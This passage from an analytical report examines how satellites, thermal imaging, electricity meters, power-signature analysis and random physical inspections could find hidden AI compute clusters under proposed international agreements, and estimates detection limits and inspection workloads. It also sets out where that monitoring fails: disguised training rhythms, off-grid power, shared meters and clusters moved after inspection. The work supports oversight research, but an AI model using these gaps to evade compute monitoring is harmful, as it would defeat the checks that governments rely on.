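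The perfect score above 10 MW needs similar caution. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites the sample contained, or how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data center. False alarms could easily overwhelm a national search. If the program wrongly flagged 1% of American commercial buildings, inspectors would have to check 59,000 buildings, while a 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. The test also used sites with already recorded capacities, so it measured how well the program recognised known data centers, which is easier than finding hidden ones.

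Koopmanschap and Barten concede that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis. They argue that a single study can show that detection is possible at that size, but not that it is impossible below it. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect. Parshall also says that satellites readily detect facilities above 10 MW, but cites Koopmanschap and Barten for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

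### Heat seen from orbit

An infrared camera records heat, so it could in principle distinguish a busy chiller from an idle one. The sharpest published example comes from SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal satellite images. It photographed a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, one of the largest data centers in the United States. The image shows which rooftop chillers and transformers were warm, and therefore which parts of the site were running.

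The satellite, HotSat-1, had a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to the European Space Agency. That is seven times coarser than the 50 cm analysts want for ordinary photographs. The 12-metre container that holds 100 H100s would be three or four pixels long and less than one pixel wide, so its heat would blend with that of the ground beside it.

HotSat-1's camera has since failed, the space-industry outlet Payload reported. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents the first pictures from HotSat-1's successor, which show a Cuban refinery and two other energy sites. The new satellite photographed the refinery two days before the Cuban government announced its first products from domestic crude oil.

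In these cases the analysts already knew where the site was, and they used thermal images to determine whether it was operating. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW building on the Vineland data-center campus that had all its rooftop cooling in place and a reported start date of October 2025. SynMax concluded from drone images taken in March 2026 that the building was still not operating. An inspector with only an ordinary photograph might have counted it as a working data center. SatVu and SynMax both sell this kind of monitoring, so the examples they publish are likely to be their successes.

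Using heat to find an unknown site is harder, because many other things are warm. Masley argues that data centers looked hot in a study of satellite temperature readings because buildings have hotter surfaces than open land, not because of the computers inside. Such readings would not distinguish a data center from a warehouse. Sharper images can pick out individual cooling units, but a 100-chip cluster uses the same units as ordinary businesses. Pictures taken on cold nights might help distinguish a cluster, which needs cooling at all hours, from most offices, which need little cooling then, but cold stores and supermarkets also need cooling at night. For large sites, infrared does seem as promising as Wasil and colleagues hoped, but the published images do not show that it can find small ones.

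### Aircraft, drones and sensors on the ground

Drones and crewed aircraft fly low enough to show details a few centimetres across, and they can photograph a building from the side. This settles some questions that satellite pictures leave open, such as what kind of machine is on a roof. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to identify equipment and to learn when a site has started operating. But aircraft can show only the outside of a building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect them to have the same difficulty as satellites, because an ordinary air conditioner looks no more suspicious in a sharper picture.

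Aircraft also need access to the airspace. A government running a large secret cluster could refuse it, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that governments are the most likely owners of large hidden sites. If a small private cluster is in a country that has joined the agreement, the authorities there control the airspace and could survey every town, but they would not know which roofs to look for.

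Sensors on the ground can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, or the electromagnetic emissions of computers. They have to be near the building, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. Monitoring internet traffic misses the heavy, distinctive traffic of a training run, which stays on the cluster's internal network. The traffic that leaves is modest and irregular. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss both methods only briefly and do not estimate the cluster size below which either would fail.

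### What a public search has found

Epoch AI's catalogue is the best public evidence of what a determined search can find using satellite images and documents. It opened with 13 of the largest American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that in November 2025 it covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, a figure Koopmanschap and Barten also use. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

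The remaining half may not be hard to find. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, focuses on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. The rapid growth in coverage suggests that the 2025 figure was low more because the staff had not been looking for long than because of any limit on what satellites can show. A government could also draw on tax records, customs data and the legal power to demand answers.

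The catalogue is less informative about whether sites can be found from images alone, because most entries begin with a news story, a company announcement or another database. In one case, the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi. Epoch AI's researchers then searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, found likely buildings and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident, as when a search for one of Meta's data centers in Ohio turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby, but a written source had led them to that business park.

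Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency similarly uses satellite images as a matter of routine, to check what governments have told it and to plan inspections. For AI, this would work best on declared or reported sites. Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many data centers below 100 MW, which together could hold a significant share of the world's AI computing power. A 100 MW site can hold 60,000 H100s or more, so a search that depends on publicity can miss even a site well above the 10 MW limit.

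### The limit compared with the proposed thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to hide them. Below that size, detection worsens sharply. They think that deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 cannot be ruled out, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They call this upper range very uncertain, because researchers have studied deliberate hiding much less than ordinary visibility.

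The detection limit depends on a site's heat and power use, so more computing fits under it as chips become more efficient. On Parshall's assumptions, the 10 MW that supplies a little over 6,000 H100s would supply B200s equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. With each more efficient generation of chips, a satellite that could always find a 10 MW site would therefore miss clusters with more computing power.

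Satellites could help enforce only two of the thresholds in the draft agreements, the outright bans on very large clusters. Aguirre's ban, at roughly 100,000 H100s, is well within their range if nobody hides the site, and the ban in *A Narrow Path*, at roughly 10,000, is at the edge of it. The licensing thresholds in both proposals are too low for satellites to help, and MIRI's threshold is about 600 times lower than the satellite limit. The 32 H100s that can host Kimi K3 draw roughly 1/200 of 10 MW, so finding them would require evidence other than the building's exterior.

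## What electricity meters can see at each size

Thirty-two H100s leave almost no trace on the outside of a building, but they use about as much electricity as 42 American homes, and a meter normally records that use. Unlike a photograph of the roof, the meter record also shows when the machines run. In November 2026, Parshall concluded that grid data can reveal an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, the size of MIRI's proposed threshold. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten had concluded that a load about four times as large has no distinguishing power signature.

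### From the power plant to the meter

Electricity in the United States leaves about 12,000 to 15,000 power plants on high-voltage lines, and substations split it into smaller flows at lower voltages. The last substations send it out along about 200,000 feeders, the lines that run through neighbourhoods. Transformers on poles or on the ground then lower the voltage further for customers, most of whom have their own meters. Apart from a few percent lost as heat, the power entering any branch of this network equals the power its customers use.

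The table shows how large the 26 kW load of 16 H100s is at several points on the grid. It extends Parshall's figures to bigger clusters by assuming the same 1.6 kW per chip.

| Point on the grid | 16 H100s | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 kV transmission line | 0.1% of the flow | 0.6% | 6% |
| Last substation (10–100 MW) | 0.03–0.3% | 0.2–2% | 2–16% |
| Typical feeder at its peak (6.5 MW) | 0.4% | 2.5% | 25% |
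| Pole transformer for homes (25–50 kW) | Half to all of its capacity | 3–6 times its capacity | Over 30 times its capacity |

Parshall gives a higher share for the feeder. A feeder has three wires, called phases, that each carry a third of the load. If a 26 kW cluster draws all its power from one phase, it accounts for about 1% of that phase's load at peak demand and 3 to 5% at the daytime minimum. If it draws equally from all three, its share of each is a third as large.

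### Average load and load factor

Parshall's main method needs only each customer's average load and load factor. Average load is the energy used divided by the number of hours. Load factor is the average load divided by the peak, which on American commercial bills is often the highest 15-minute average of the month. A shop that draws 40 kW for twelve hours a day and 10 kW for the other twelve averages 25 kW, almost the same as 16 H100s. But its load factor is 25 ÷ 40, or 0.63, while chips that train a model day and night have a load factor near 1. Most businesses close at night, and Parshall puts their typical load factor at around 0.5.

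Size alone rules out most buildings, and load factor rules out nearly all the rest. In a 2018 government survey, about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, or 16%, averaged more than 25 kW. Parshall examined 796 metered buildings that averaged 50 kW or more. Only six (0.8%) had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month, and 4% exceeded 0.9 in at least one month. A simulation of the national building stock gave far lower shares, but its buildings have sharper peaks than real ones, so Parshall relies on the measured sample.

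If the 0.8% rate held for all 943,000 buildings, about 7,500 would look like a separately metered cluster. The sample contained only six such buildings, so the true number could be anywhere from about 2,600 to 15,000 by chance alone. The sample may also be unrepresentative. It came mostly from universities and public buildings, so it probably contained few cold stores or telephone exchanges, which run at all hours. It also left out buildings averaging between 25 and 50 kW, the range that includes a 16-chip site, and metered equipment outside buildings, such as pumping stations.

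Even a list several times longer would be useful, because an inspector could cross off a cold store or a waterworks by the customer's name and then visit the remaining addresses. A high load factor shows only that something runs day and night, so Parshall's claim that a site on its own meter "can almost always be easily identified" is too strong if it means that the meter identifies a GPU cluster. But the two numbers do reduce millions of meters to a list that inspectors could work through.

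Most of the necessary data already exists. About 85% of American commercial meters are smart meters, which can record electricity use every 15 minutes or every hour. Around 3 million commercial meters are not smart meters.

Homes are easier to screen, because the cluster's 26 kW is about 20 times what an average household uses. It would also take up at least half the capacity of a typical pole transformer. Parshall considers residential sites very unlikely, which seems right for 16 H100s if someone checks the records. Utilities looking for cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines have found smaller loads in homes.

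### Seeing a cluster switch on

A utility could also monitor a feeder for the sudden rise in load when a cluster starts. One instrument on the feeder covers many customers, including any who have bypassed their meters. Parshall tested this idea with recordings from the Caltech campus and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

The meters were more than precise enough to measure the 26 kW step from a 16-chip cluster. A common type of commercial meter may be wrong by up to 0.5%, or 5 kW on a flow of 1 MW, but most of that error stays the same from one minute to the next, so it does not hide a change. After Parshall corrected for the steady difference between two Caltech meters on either side of a transformer, they agreed to within about 0.2 kW. The cluster's step is about 100 times larger.

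The main limit on detection is the other equipment on the line. At a Caltech meter carrying about 1 MW, ordinary load produced a step of 30 to 53 kW about once a day, larger than the 26 kW step from a 16-chip cluster. Between midnight and 5 a.m., the typical fluctuation fell to 3 to 4 kW, so the cluster's step would be seven or eight times as large, but ordinary equipment still produced a step of 18 to 20 kW about one night in five. At Berkeley, the largest night-time steps reached 26 to 30 kW, so a 16-chip cluster would not reliably stand out there at any hour.

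Subtracting the readings of meters further down the line, a calculation called an energy balance, removes much of this background. The loads those meters record cancel out, leaving losses, noise and any unmetered electricity. On the Caltech network, the remaining fluctuation was around 4 or 5 kW, so a 26 kW step was five to seven times as large even by day. The improvement was smaller for rare events, since the remainder still jumped by 19 to 24 kW about once a day.

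In this form, an energy balance detects only changes, because a cluster that was already running when monitoring began looks like part of the steady losses. It also misses a cluster whose electricity is all accurately metered, because metered use is subtracted from the supply. The method is therefore suited to finding stolen power, while load factor is suited to finding power that is paid for. Neither works well when the cluster is behind a larger customer's meter and that customer pays for the cluster's electricity along with its own.

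Parshall then added a simulated 16-chip cluster to the recordings at random times and counted how often a program noticed it starting. With the load spread over all three phases, the results depended heavily on where the meter was:

- At the main supply of one building, with a load of about 250 kW, the program caught 98 to 100% of the starts and raised at most two or three false alarms a week.
- At a section of the campus network carrying about 1.2 MW, it caught about a fifth of the starts in March and summer, with 5 to 21 false alarms a week, and none in winter. It caught more than 90% of starts by a 32-chip cluster in March and summer.
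- At the main campus supply, which carries about 5.5 MW, it did no better than chance.

A cluster on a single phase was much easier to find, and the program detected nearly every start at the first two meters. But at the third meter, the closest in size to a typical American feeder, the single-phase results varied widely with the season and the alarm setting. Parshall's statement that a feeder instrument can often pick out a single start at night therefore looks optimistic for an ordinary feeder. A Canadian utility has used energy balances on its feeders to find stolen power, but Parshall has not tested whether an energy balance would show a single cluster switching on. A feeder may have more than a thousand customer meters, which may report only every 15 minutes or every hour, on slightly different clocks.

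False alarms are a bigger obstacle to a national search. If each of the 200,000 feeders raised one a day, investigators would receive about 6 million a month. For now, watching for starts seems better suited to checking a suspicious street or building than to searching a country. The tests also cover only two sites, and Parshall says AI wrote the appendices that report them, so it would be worth having someone else repeat them.

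### Does a 100 kW load blend in?

Koopmanschap and Barten also describe a data center's load as high, continuous and flat, and they agree that most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But they argue that too many other customers have a similarly flat load. At 10 MW, they point to smelters, paper mills and 137 American cryptocurrency mines. At 1 MW, the cluster's load resembles that of large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses. At 100 kW, they say, it resembles that of mid-sized businesses that run refrigeration, telecoms or round-the-clock operations, of which the United States has "millions".

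That number is too high. Koopmanschap and Barten take it from a table in the 2018 survey that sorts buildings by size, without regard to how much electricity they use or when. Parshall used the same survey's electricity figures, which show that fewer than a million buildings averaged 25 kW or more. Fewer still must average 100 kW, and if the 0.8% share is roughly right, at most a few thousand draw that much steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten never estimate how many customers have a flat load, which is the number an inspector would need.

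A flat 100 kW load does not point to AI in particular. Neither does a flat 10 MW load, but few enough customers have one that a government can know each of them by name. At any size, the pattern is useful in practice only if inspectors can visit every customer who fits it, which would be possible for a few thousand customers but not for millions.

The papers also reach different conclusions because they assume different inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring needs the cooperation of the utility, which a hostile government could refuse. Parshall's conclusion covers only a country searching its own territory with measurements it trusts. Both can be right, since American authorities could use meter data to find a private cluster in Ohio but could not rely on it to find one that another government was protecting. Even within the United States, collecting the data raises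 privacy questions. Parshall notes that American law protects businesses from searches less strictly than homes, and that authorities can use administrative warrants to inspect businesses.

### Does hosting produce a flat load?

Parshall's calculations assume that the hidden chips are training a model. Training produces a steady load, which resembles a large industrial load when measured hour by hour, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems that data centers cause. But the 2023 claim was about hosting, and the same review reports that hosting's power use rises and falls with users' activity over the day and the week.

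The size of that swing is uncertain. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a typical pattern in which hosting uses 90 to 100% of a site's capacity during business hours and 45 to 50% between 1 and 5 a.m. Such a site would have a load factor of roughly 0.75, which is higher than that of most businesses but too low to pass Parshall's 0.9 test. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) measured the power H100s used and scaled it up to a whole simulated data center, where the load also varied with what users were doing.

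Records from the Chinese company Alibaba suggest a much smaller swing. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) used a 185-day log of 155,410 of the company's GPUs, which did a mixture of training, hosting and other work. Li estimated that the fleet drew 56 MW on average and that its load varied by only about 6% within a day. The load factor for the whole period was 0.82, but the fleet's power use grew by 39% in that time, so its early load was low compared with the final peak. The load factor was probably higher over a single month, the period that Parshall's test uses.

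Much of this steadiness comes from power that GPUs draw even when idle. A chip that is generating text draws a good deal more, even when its processors appear lightly used, because it spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory. Li assumed that such a chip draws at least 43% of its rated power. The log contains no meter readings, so the steadiness depends partly on such assumptions. The log also covers a very large fleet, where one user's quiet hour coincides with another's busy one, an averaging effect that a single server lacks.

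The pattern also depends on how the model is used. A service for office workers is quiet at night, but a dangerous model working through long tasks on its own could keep running overnight. The load of a hidden cluster running such agents would probably look more like that of training than that of a commercial chatbot. If the cluster ran only one agent, most of its capacity would be idle, and its load would be flat but lower than the 1.6 kW per chip used so far. The load-factor test might still work there, but the site would be less likely to reach the 25 kW that puts it on the list.

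Inspectors could lower the minimum load factor from 0.9 to, say, 0.7 to include hosting whose power use follows a daily cycle. That would also include more ordinary buildings, and Parshall does not give the number with load factors between 0.7 and 0.9.

### Telling training from hosting

A detailed enough power record can also show what kind of work the chips are doing. When many GPUs train one model together, they all calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to detect this rhythm from a single meter at the site's power supply. Their program tracks the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, using a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave searches.

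On simulated data, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. When simulated operators tried to disguise their training, the most effective disguise hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the program still caught 87% of the disguised runs over a full day. In a small experiment, the disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model to the same standard.

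The program was designed to recognise training at a site that has declared only hosting. It does not detect hosting itself. A hosting server adds and drops requests at every step, so its power varies without a steady rhythm. The program would help indirectly with the 2023 claim, by making it harder to train a new dangerous model in a declared building.

The program might also miss training on small clusters. It looks for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, a range based on published descriptions of large data centers. The three real training jobs that Parshall used ran on 8 or 16 GPUs and repeated once every 10 to 16 seconds, or at most about 0.1 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues say an inspector could extend the range downward by analysing longer stretches of data. But nobody has tried the program on readings from a real multi-GPU site, and some ordinary work, such as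 processing a large batch of documents, may produce a similar rhythm.

Ordinary electricity records are much too slow for the program, which needs at least two readings a second. A commercial smart meter typically stores one every 15 minutes. Parshall found that detecting the slower rhythm of the small jobs would need a reading at least every 5 to 8 seconds. Many instruments already measure that fast but do not store or send the readings. With faster data, Parshall could detect the rhythm of a 16-chip cluster on a single phase at every meter tested, including the 5.5 MW campus supply. When the load was spread evenly over three phases, the rhythm mostly disappeared into the background.

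### The smallest load that power records can reveal

None of these methods covers a cluster that generates its own electricity. Parshall leaves off-grid power for future work, and Koopmanschap and Barten count it as a weakness of power monitoring at every size. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest monitoring off-grid generation as well as the grid. They note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might be able to power even a very large site in secret. For a small cluster, a diesel generator supplying 26 kW would burn roughly 190 litres a day. Inspectors would have to look for fuel deliveries, exhaust and noise, which utility records don't show.

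For clusters on the grid, the smallest detectable size depends on power draw, and newer chips draw less power for the same amount of computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the load of a cluster equivalent to 16 H100s would fall from 26 kW to about 10 kW in two years and 4 kW in four. Improvement has been slower so far. By Parshall's figures, the most efficient version of NVIDIA's next generation of chips, announced two years after the H100, needs about 15 kW to match 16 H100s. Parshall expects the broad result to hold as chips improve, but does not say for how long.

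The smallest clusters able to host a large model draw less than 25 kW. Published guides describe running models of up to a trillion parameters on four B200s, which on Parshall's assumptions would draw about 9 kW at the meter. That is more than seven times the average household's use but ordinary for a business, since 84% of American commercial buildings average less than 25 kW. To find such a cluster among businesses, an inspector would have to rely almost entirely on load factor, and Parshall's sample contains no buildings that small. Mobile-phone masts, pumps and small shops with refrigerators may also have fairly flat loads, so the list of candidates could be much longer than 7,500, though nobody has measured it.

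One to four H100s draw between 1.6 and 6.4 kW, about the range from an electric heater to a home car charger. NVIDIA sells a desktop machine with one of its newest data-center chips that is rated at 1.6 kW. Running all month, a load in this range would more than double an average household's electricity use, so a utility comparing this year's bills with last year's might notice it. But installing electric heating or charging a second car could have the same effect. In a business, a load this small would attract no attention.

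Power records can therefore reveal far smaller clusters than satellites can, but only if the authorities trust the meters and the cluster has its own meter. Under those conditions, the detection limit at a business address is probably between 10 and 25 kW, or about 6 to 16 H100s at full load. In a home it is lower, perhaps a few kilowatts. The method may not work at any size against a foreign government that controls its own utilities.

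## How many buildings would have to be inspected

Electricity records help least when a cluster shares a meter with a larger customer. Inspectors can still use the records to identify customers large enough to host a cluster, but they would then have to visit them. The number of visits depends on how many such customers there are and how many hidden sites the inspectors are looking for.

### Customers large enough to be hosts

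Parshall counts a customer as a possible host only if its average load is at least five times the cluster's, reasoning that anyone checking the records would notice a larger addition. Sixteen H100s draw about 26 kW, so their host must average at least 128 kW. By this rule, the United States has about 235,000 possible hosts for a 16-chip cluster and fewer than 1,000 for a 2,048-chip one. Parshall does not give a count for 128 chips, but the paper's inspection figures imply about 21,000. A 20,000-chip cluster has only about fifty possible hosts, all industrial sites such as refineries, steel mills and chip factories.

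Koopmanschap and Barten noted that the number of candidate buildings grows as clusters shrink, and these counts show how fast. Reducing the cluster from 128 chips to 16, a factor of eight, multiplies the number of buildings that could host it by eleven.

Some of the counts are more reliable than others because Parshall took the commercial buildings from a 2018 government survey but estimated the number of large factories from their industry and workforce. A 2,048-chip cluster needs a host building that averages over 16 MW, and no building in the survey averaged more than 13 MW, so the count for clusters of that size comes entirely from the factory estimates.

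The rule also depends on power rather than chip count. A server with eight B200s has slightly more computing power than sixteen H100s but draws only about 18 kW, so a customer averaging 90 kW could host it. Parshall counts 1.22 million customer accounts that average at least 26 kW. Interpolating between that figure and the 235,000 gives about 340,000 possible hosts for the B200 server. More efficient chips therefore increase the number of possible hosts to inspect, even if the hidden site's computing power stays the same.

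### How many random visits it takes

Suppose there are k hidden sites among H possible hosts, and inspectors visit n hosts at random, never the same one twice. Each hidden site escapes with probability 1 − n/H. If there are few hidden sites compared with hosts, all k of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/H)^k. Inspectors who want a 95% chance of finding at least one site set this equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

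n = H × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

Parshall applies this to a large training run spread over about 130 sites with 16 chips each. With k = 131, the term in brackets is 0.023, so inspectors have to visit 2.3% of the 235,000 hosts. That is about 5,300 visits over two years, or 2,650 a year. For comparison, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency, made 30,273 inspections in fiscal year 2025, according to its *current enforcement summary*.

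Developers can split large training runs among small sites at extra cost, but this raises k, which helps the inspector. The first site found may also lead to the others. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that physically inspecting a single site can yield evidence of the whole operation. MIRI expects the same, but acknowledges that the operator can make the links hard to trace.

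The figure of 2,650 assumes that inspectors know each site's size and therefore which list to draw from. If they do not, Parshall's estimate for the same run rises to about 6,750 visits a year, still less than a quarter of the number OSHA makes.

### Finding one hosting site

Running one copy of a finished model requires only one site. With k = 1, the formula reduces to n = 0.95 × H, so inspectors must visit 95% of all possible hosts to have a 95% chance of finding the cluster. In the training example, they could skip nearly 98% of the hosts because finding any one of 131 sites was enough.

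The table is a rough estimate for hosting, which Parshall does not calculate. It is based on Parshall's counts for 16, 128 and 2,048 chips, with interpolated counts for the other sizes. It keeps the two-year search period and the 1.6 kW per chip used for training.

| H100s at the site | Smallest host (average load) | Possible US hosts | Visits a year if every visit succeeds | Visits a year if half of visits fail |
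|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 16 MW | 690 | 330 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 8 MW | 1,700 | 800 | 3,700 |
| 128 | 1 MW | 21,000 | 10,000 | 47,000 |
| 100 | 800 kW | 28,000 | 13,000 | 62,000 |
| 50 | 400 kW | 63,000 | 30,000 | 140,000 |
| 32 | 260 kW | 105,000 | 50,000 | 230,000 |
| 16 | 128 kW | 235,000 | 112,000 | 520,000 |
| 10 | 80 kW | 380,000 | 180,000 | 840,000 |

If every visit succeeds, searching for clusters of about 50 chips would take as many visits as OSHA makes. A small team could search for clusters of 1,000 chips. Searching for clusters of 32 chips, the size of the published H100 configuration for Kimi K3, would take more than one and a half times as many visits as OSHA makes, and searching for clusters of 10 chips would take six times as many.

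Inspectors could settle for a lower chance of success. With one hidden site, the chance of finding it is the share of possible hosts they visit. Thirty thousand visits a year for two years would cover 57% of the possible hosts for a 32-chip cluster, 26% for 16 chips and 16% for 10. These odds might deter some people from hiding a cluster, but they would be too low if a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe.

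OSHA's output is a convenient comparison, but a government could do more inspections than that. The agency had 736 inspectors in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026), or about 41 inspections per inspector per year. At that rate, making 112,000 visits in a year would take about 2,700 inspectors. That would be a large agency, but a government could plausibly create one to deal with a serious threat. Looking for a cluster may also be quicker than a full safety inspection. Parshall cites figures showing that the electricity company Endesa made about 428,000 fraud inspections in Spain in 2024, though checking a meter is probably quicker than searching a building.

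If several copies of the model are running at separate sites, the formula gives the number of visits needed to find at least one of them. Finding one may be enough to disrupt a training run, but a hosting operation could continue from the remaining sites. To have a 95% chance of finding all ten of ten separate copies, inspectors would have to visit about 99.5% of the hosts, unless the first site they found led them to the rest.

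### Clusters that the five-times rule leaves out

The table also assumes that records alone would reveal any cluster whose host is less than five times its size. Parshall tested this by adding a simulated cluster to the records of each of 804 real meters, then running a simple program that flagged any customer whose monthly electricity use rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. The program missed 17 to 26% of the clusters whose hosts were less than five times their size, after weighting for the national mix of customers.

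About a million American accounts are between one and five times the size of a 16-chip cluster. Parshall estimates that allowing for the missed clusters would roughly double the number of random visits. The increase could be much larger for a single hosting site, because inspectors cannot tell which of the million accounts the program misclassified. To raise the chance of finding a cluster there from about 80% to 95%, they would have to visit 70 to 80% of those customers.

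The program also flagged 17 of the 804 meters when they had no cluster behind them. At that rate, inspectors would visit about 20,000 innocent customers among the million, which would occupy most of an agency the size of OSHA. Parshall calls this the most naive method possible and expects more sophisticated ones to do much better, but nobody has measured their error rates.

Inspectors could watch the hosts' own power meters for the moment a cluster switches on, which worked well in Parshall's tests at a single building. More than 90% of the possible hosts for 16 chips draw less than 1 MW on average. Even at the lowest false alarm rate in those tests, one per building every two weeks, the hosts would together produce about 100,000 false alarms a week.

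### Failed visits, deadlines and tips

Inspectors can visit the right building and still miss the cluster. The equipment may be switched off or gone when they arrive, or they may mistake it for ordinary servers. Nobody has measured how often this would happen, so Parshall calculates the effect of several failure rates.

A 50% failure rate doubles the number of visits needed when there are many hidden sites, but increases it more when there is only one. A single site has a 50% chance of remaining undetected after one visit to every host, 25% after two rounds, and 6.25% after four. Inspectors would need 4.4 rounds to reduce that chance to 5%, compared with 0.95 of a round if visits never failed. OSHA's output would then be too small for clusters of up to about 180 chips, rather than about 50. Parshall adds that even this is optimistic, because the next team is likely to miss a cluster that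 the first team overlooked.

Parshall chose the two-year search period because a secret training run gradually loses value as hardware and methods improve, so a run of more than about two years would not be worth starting. But a model that is already running can do harm from the first day. If inspectors had to find it within a month, an agency of OSHA's size could make only about 2,500 visits, enough to find a single site of about 700 chips or more. Finding a 16-chip site in that time would take 223,000 visits, seven times as many as OSHA makes in a year. The program that waits six months to flag a rise in electricity use would act too late to help.

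Information about where to look helps much more than extra inspectors. If a tip or some other record cut the list of possible hosts to a tenth, inspecting at OSHA's rate would be enough to find a single site of about 6 chips within two years. A tip that named the right county would narrow the list much further, since the United States has about 3,100 counties. For a 16-chip cluster, the average county has 75 possible hosts, which a few teams could visit in a week. A large city would have many more, but still a small fraction of the national list.

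OSHA also relies heavily on such information. More than half of its inspections in 2025 followed complaints, injuries, referrals or similar events, and it directed the rest at industries with known hazards. Few of its 30,000 inspections resemble a random draw from a list of hosts, so the comparison applies only to the amount of work, not to how inspectors choose sites.

### What inspectors would look for

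Once inside a building, inspectors can use evidence that is invisible from the street or the substation. Sixteen H100s come in two servers that fit in one cabinet, so they are hard to identify by size. But those servers put out about 16 kW of heat, as much as eleven portable heaters, and that heat has to be removed. In the 100-chip container that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the cooling units stand in the rows between the server cabinets. The occupants of an office or workshop with equipment like that would need to explain it.

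Inspectors can also check the wiring by having an electrician measure the current on each branch, starting at the main switchboard. At a host that averages 128 kW, a branch carrying a steady 26 kW should be easy to find and follow. At a factory that averages 10 MW, hundreds of branches may carry that much, and inspectors would need the plant's drawings and probably several days. Sites on the lists at the top of the table would therefore take longer to inspect, but those lists are short enough to allow it.

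Finding servers in a building proves little by itself, because many buildings have them. In the survey Parshall used, about 116,000 American commercial buildings reported having a data-center room. Inspectors would have to open the cabinets, identify the chips and count them, because under MIRI's draft a server with eight H100s is lawful without registration, but one with eight B200s is over the limit.

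Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty at sites where some of the equipment is legitimate. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how they measure materials on site and check that a facility's layout matches what its owner declared. In a server room, inspectors could similarly compare the rooms with the floor plan and the equipment with the owner's purchase records.

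*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as a method that governments could use now, but says it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. The lack of continuous monitoring also weakens the random search, because the formula assumes that the cluster stays in one place for two years. If the cluster moves into a building a week after an inspection, the inspectors will already have ruled that building out.

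### The right to enter

U.S. courts already allow something close to random inspection of businesses. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a business may turn away an OSHA inspector who has no warrant. It also held that a judge can issue a warrant without evidence against that particular business if the agency chose it under a neutral general plan. A random draw from a list of large electricity users would seem to qualify, though a search for AI chips would be a new use of the rule. Congress would first have to authorize an agency to carry out such inspections.

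Some buildings would be hard to inspect even with that power. Parshall leaves data centers off the list of hosts, assuming that a treaty would already require their owners to declare them. But most data centers do little AI work, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some run classified government networks, which would make physical inspection politically difficult. It puts the total number of medium and large data centers in the hundreds or thousands. An extra cabinet of servers would attract less attention there than almost anywhere else, so a regime that did not inspect data centers would have a serious gap.

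Most proposals for agreements between countries rely on challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice when it suspects another of cheating. Wasil and colleagues take the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI's plan would let the United States and China choose sites to inspect at random or on suspicion. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also lists international search warrants among its tools against covert projects. A government could still refuse to let inspectors in, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself, so that a government would gain less by refusing.

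The history of nuclear inspections shows why the right to visit undeclared sites matters. According to Baker, the International Atomic Energy Agency's earlier inspections concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq nearly developed a nuclear weapon while under inspection. Governments then strengthened the system, partly through Additional Protocols, which made it much easier politically to inspect suspect sites. Baker finds no known major failure under the stronger system. But national intelligence services tell the agency where to look, and a secret nuclear facility is far larger than a cabinet of servers.

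Rival governments have also accepted far fewer visits than the numbers in the table. Rahman cites the 18 visits a year between the United States and Russia from 2011 to 2022 as a precedent for AI. In a country with as many possible hosts as the United States, 18 random visits a year for two years would have about a 5% chance of finding a single 2,048-chip site and about a 1 in 6,500 chance of finding a single 16-chip site.

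## How utilities and police have found hidden loads of similar size

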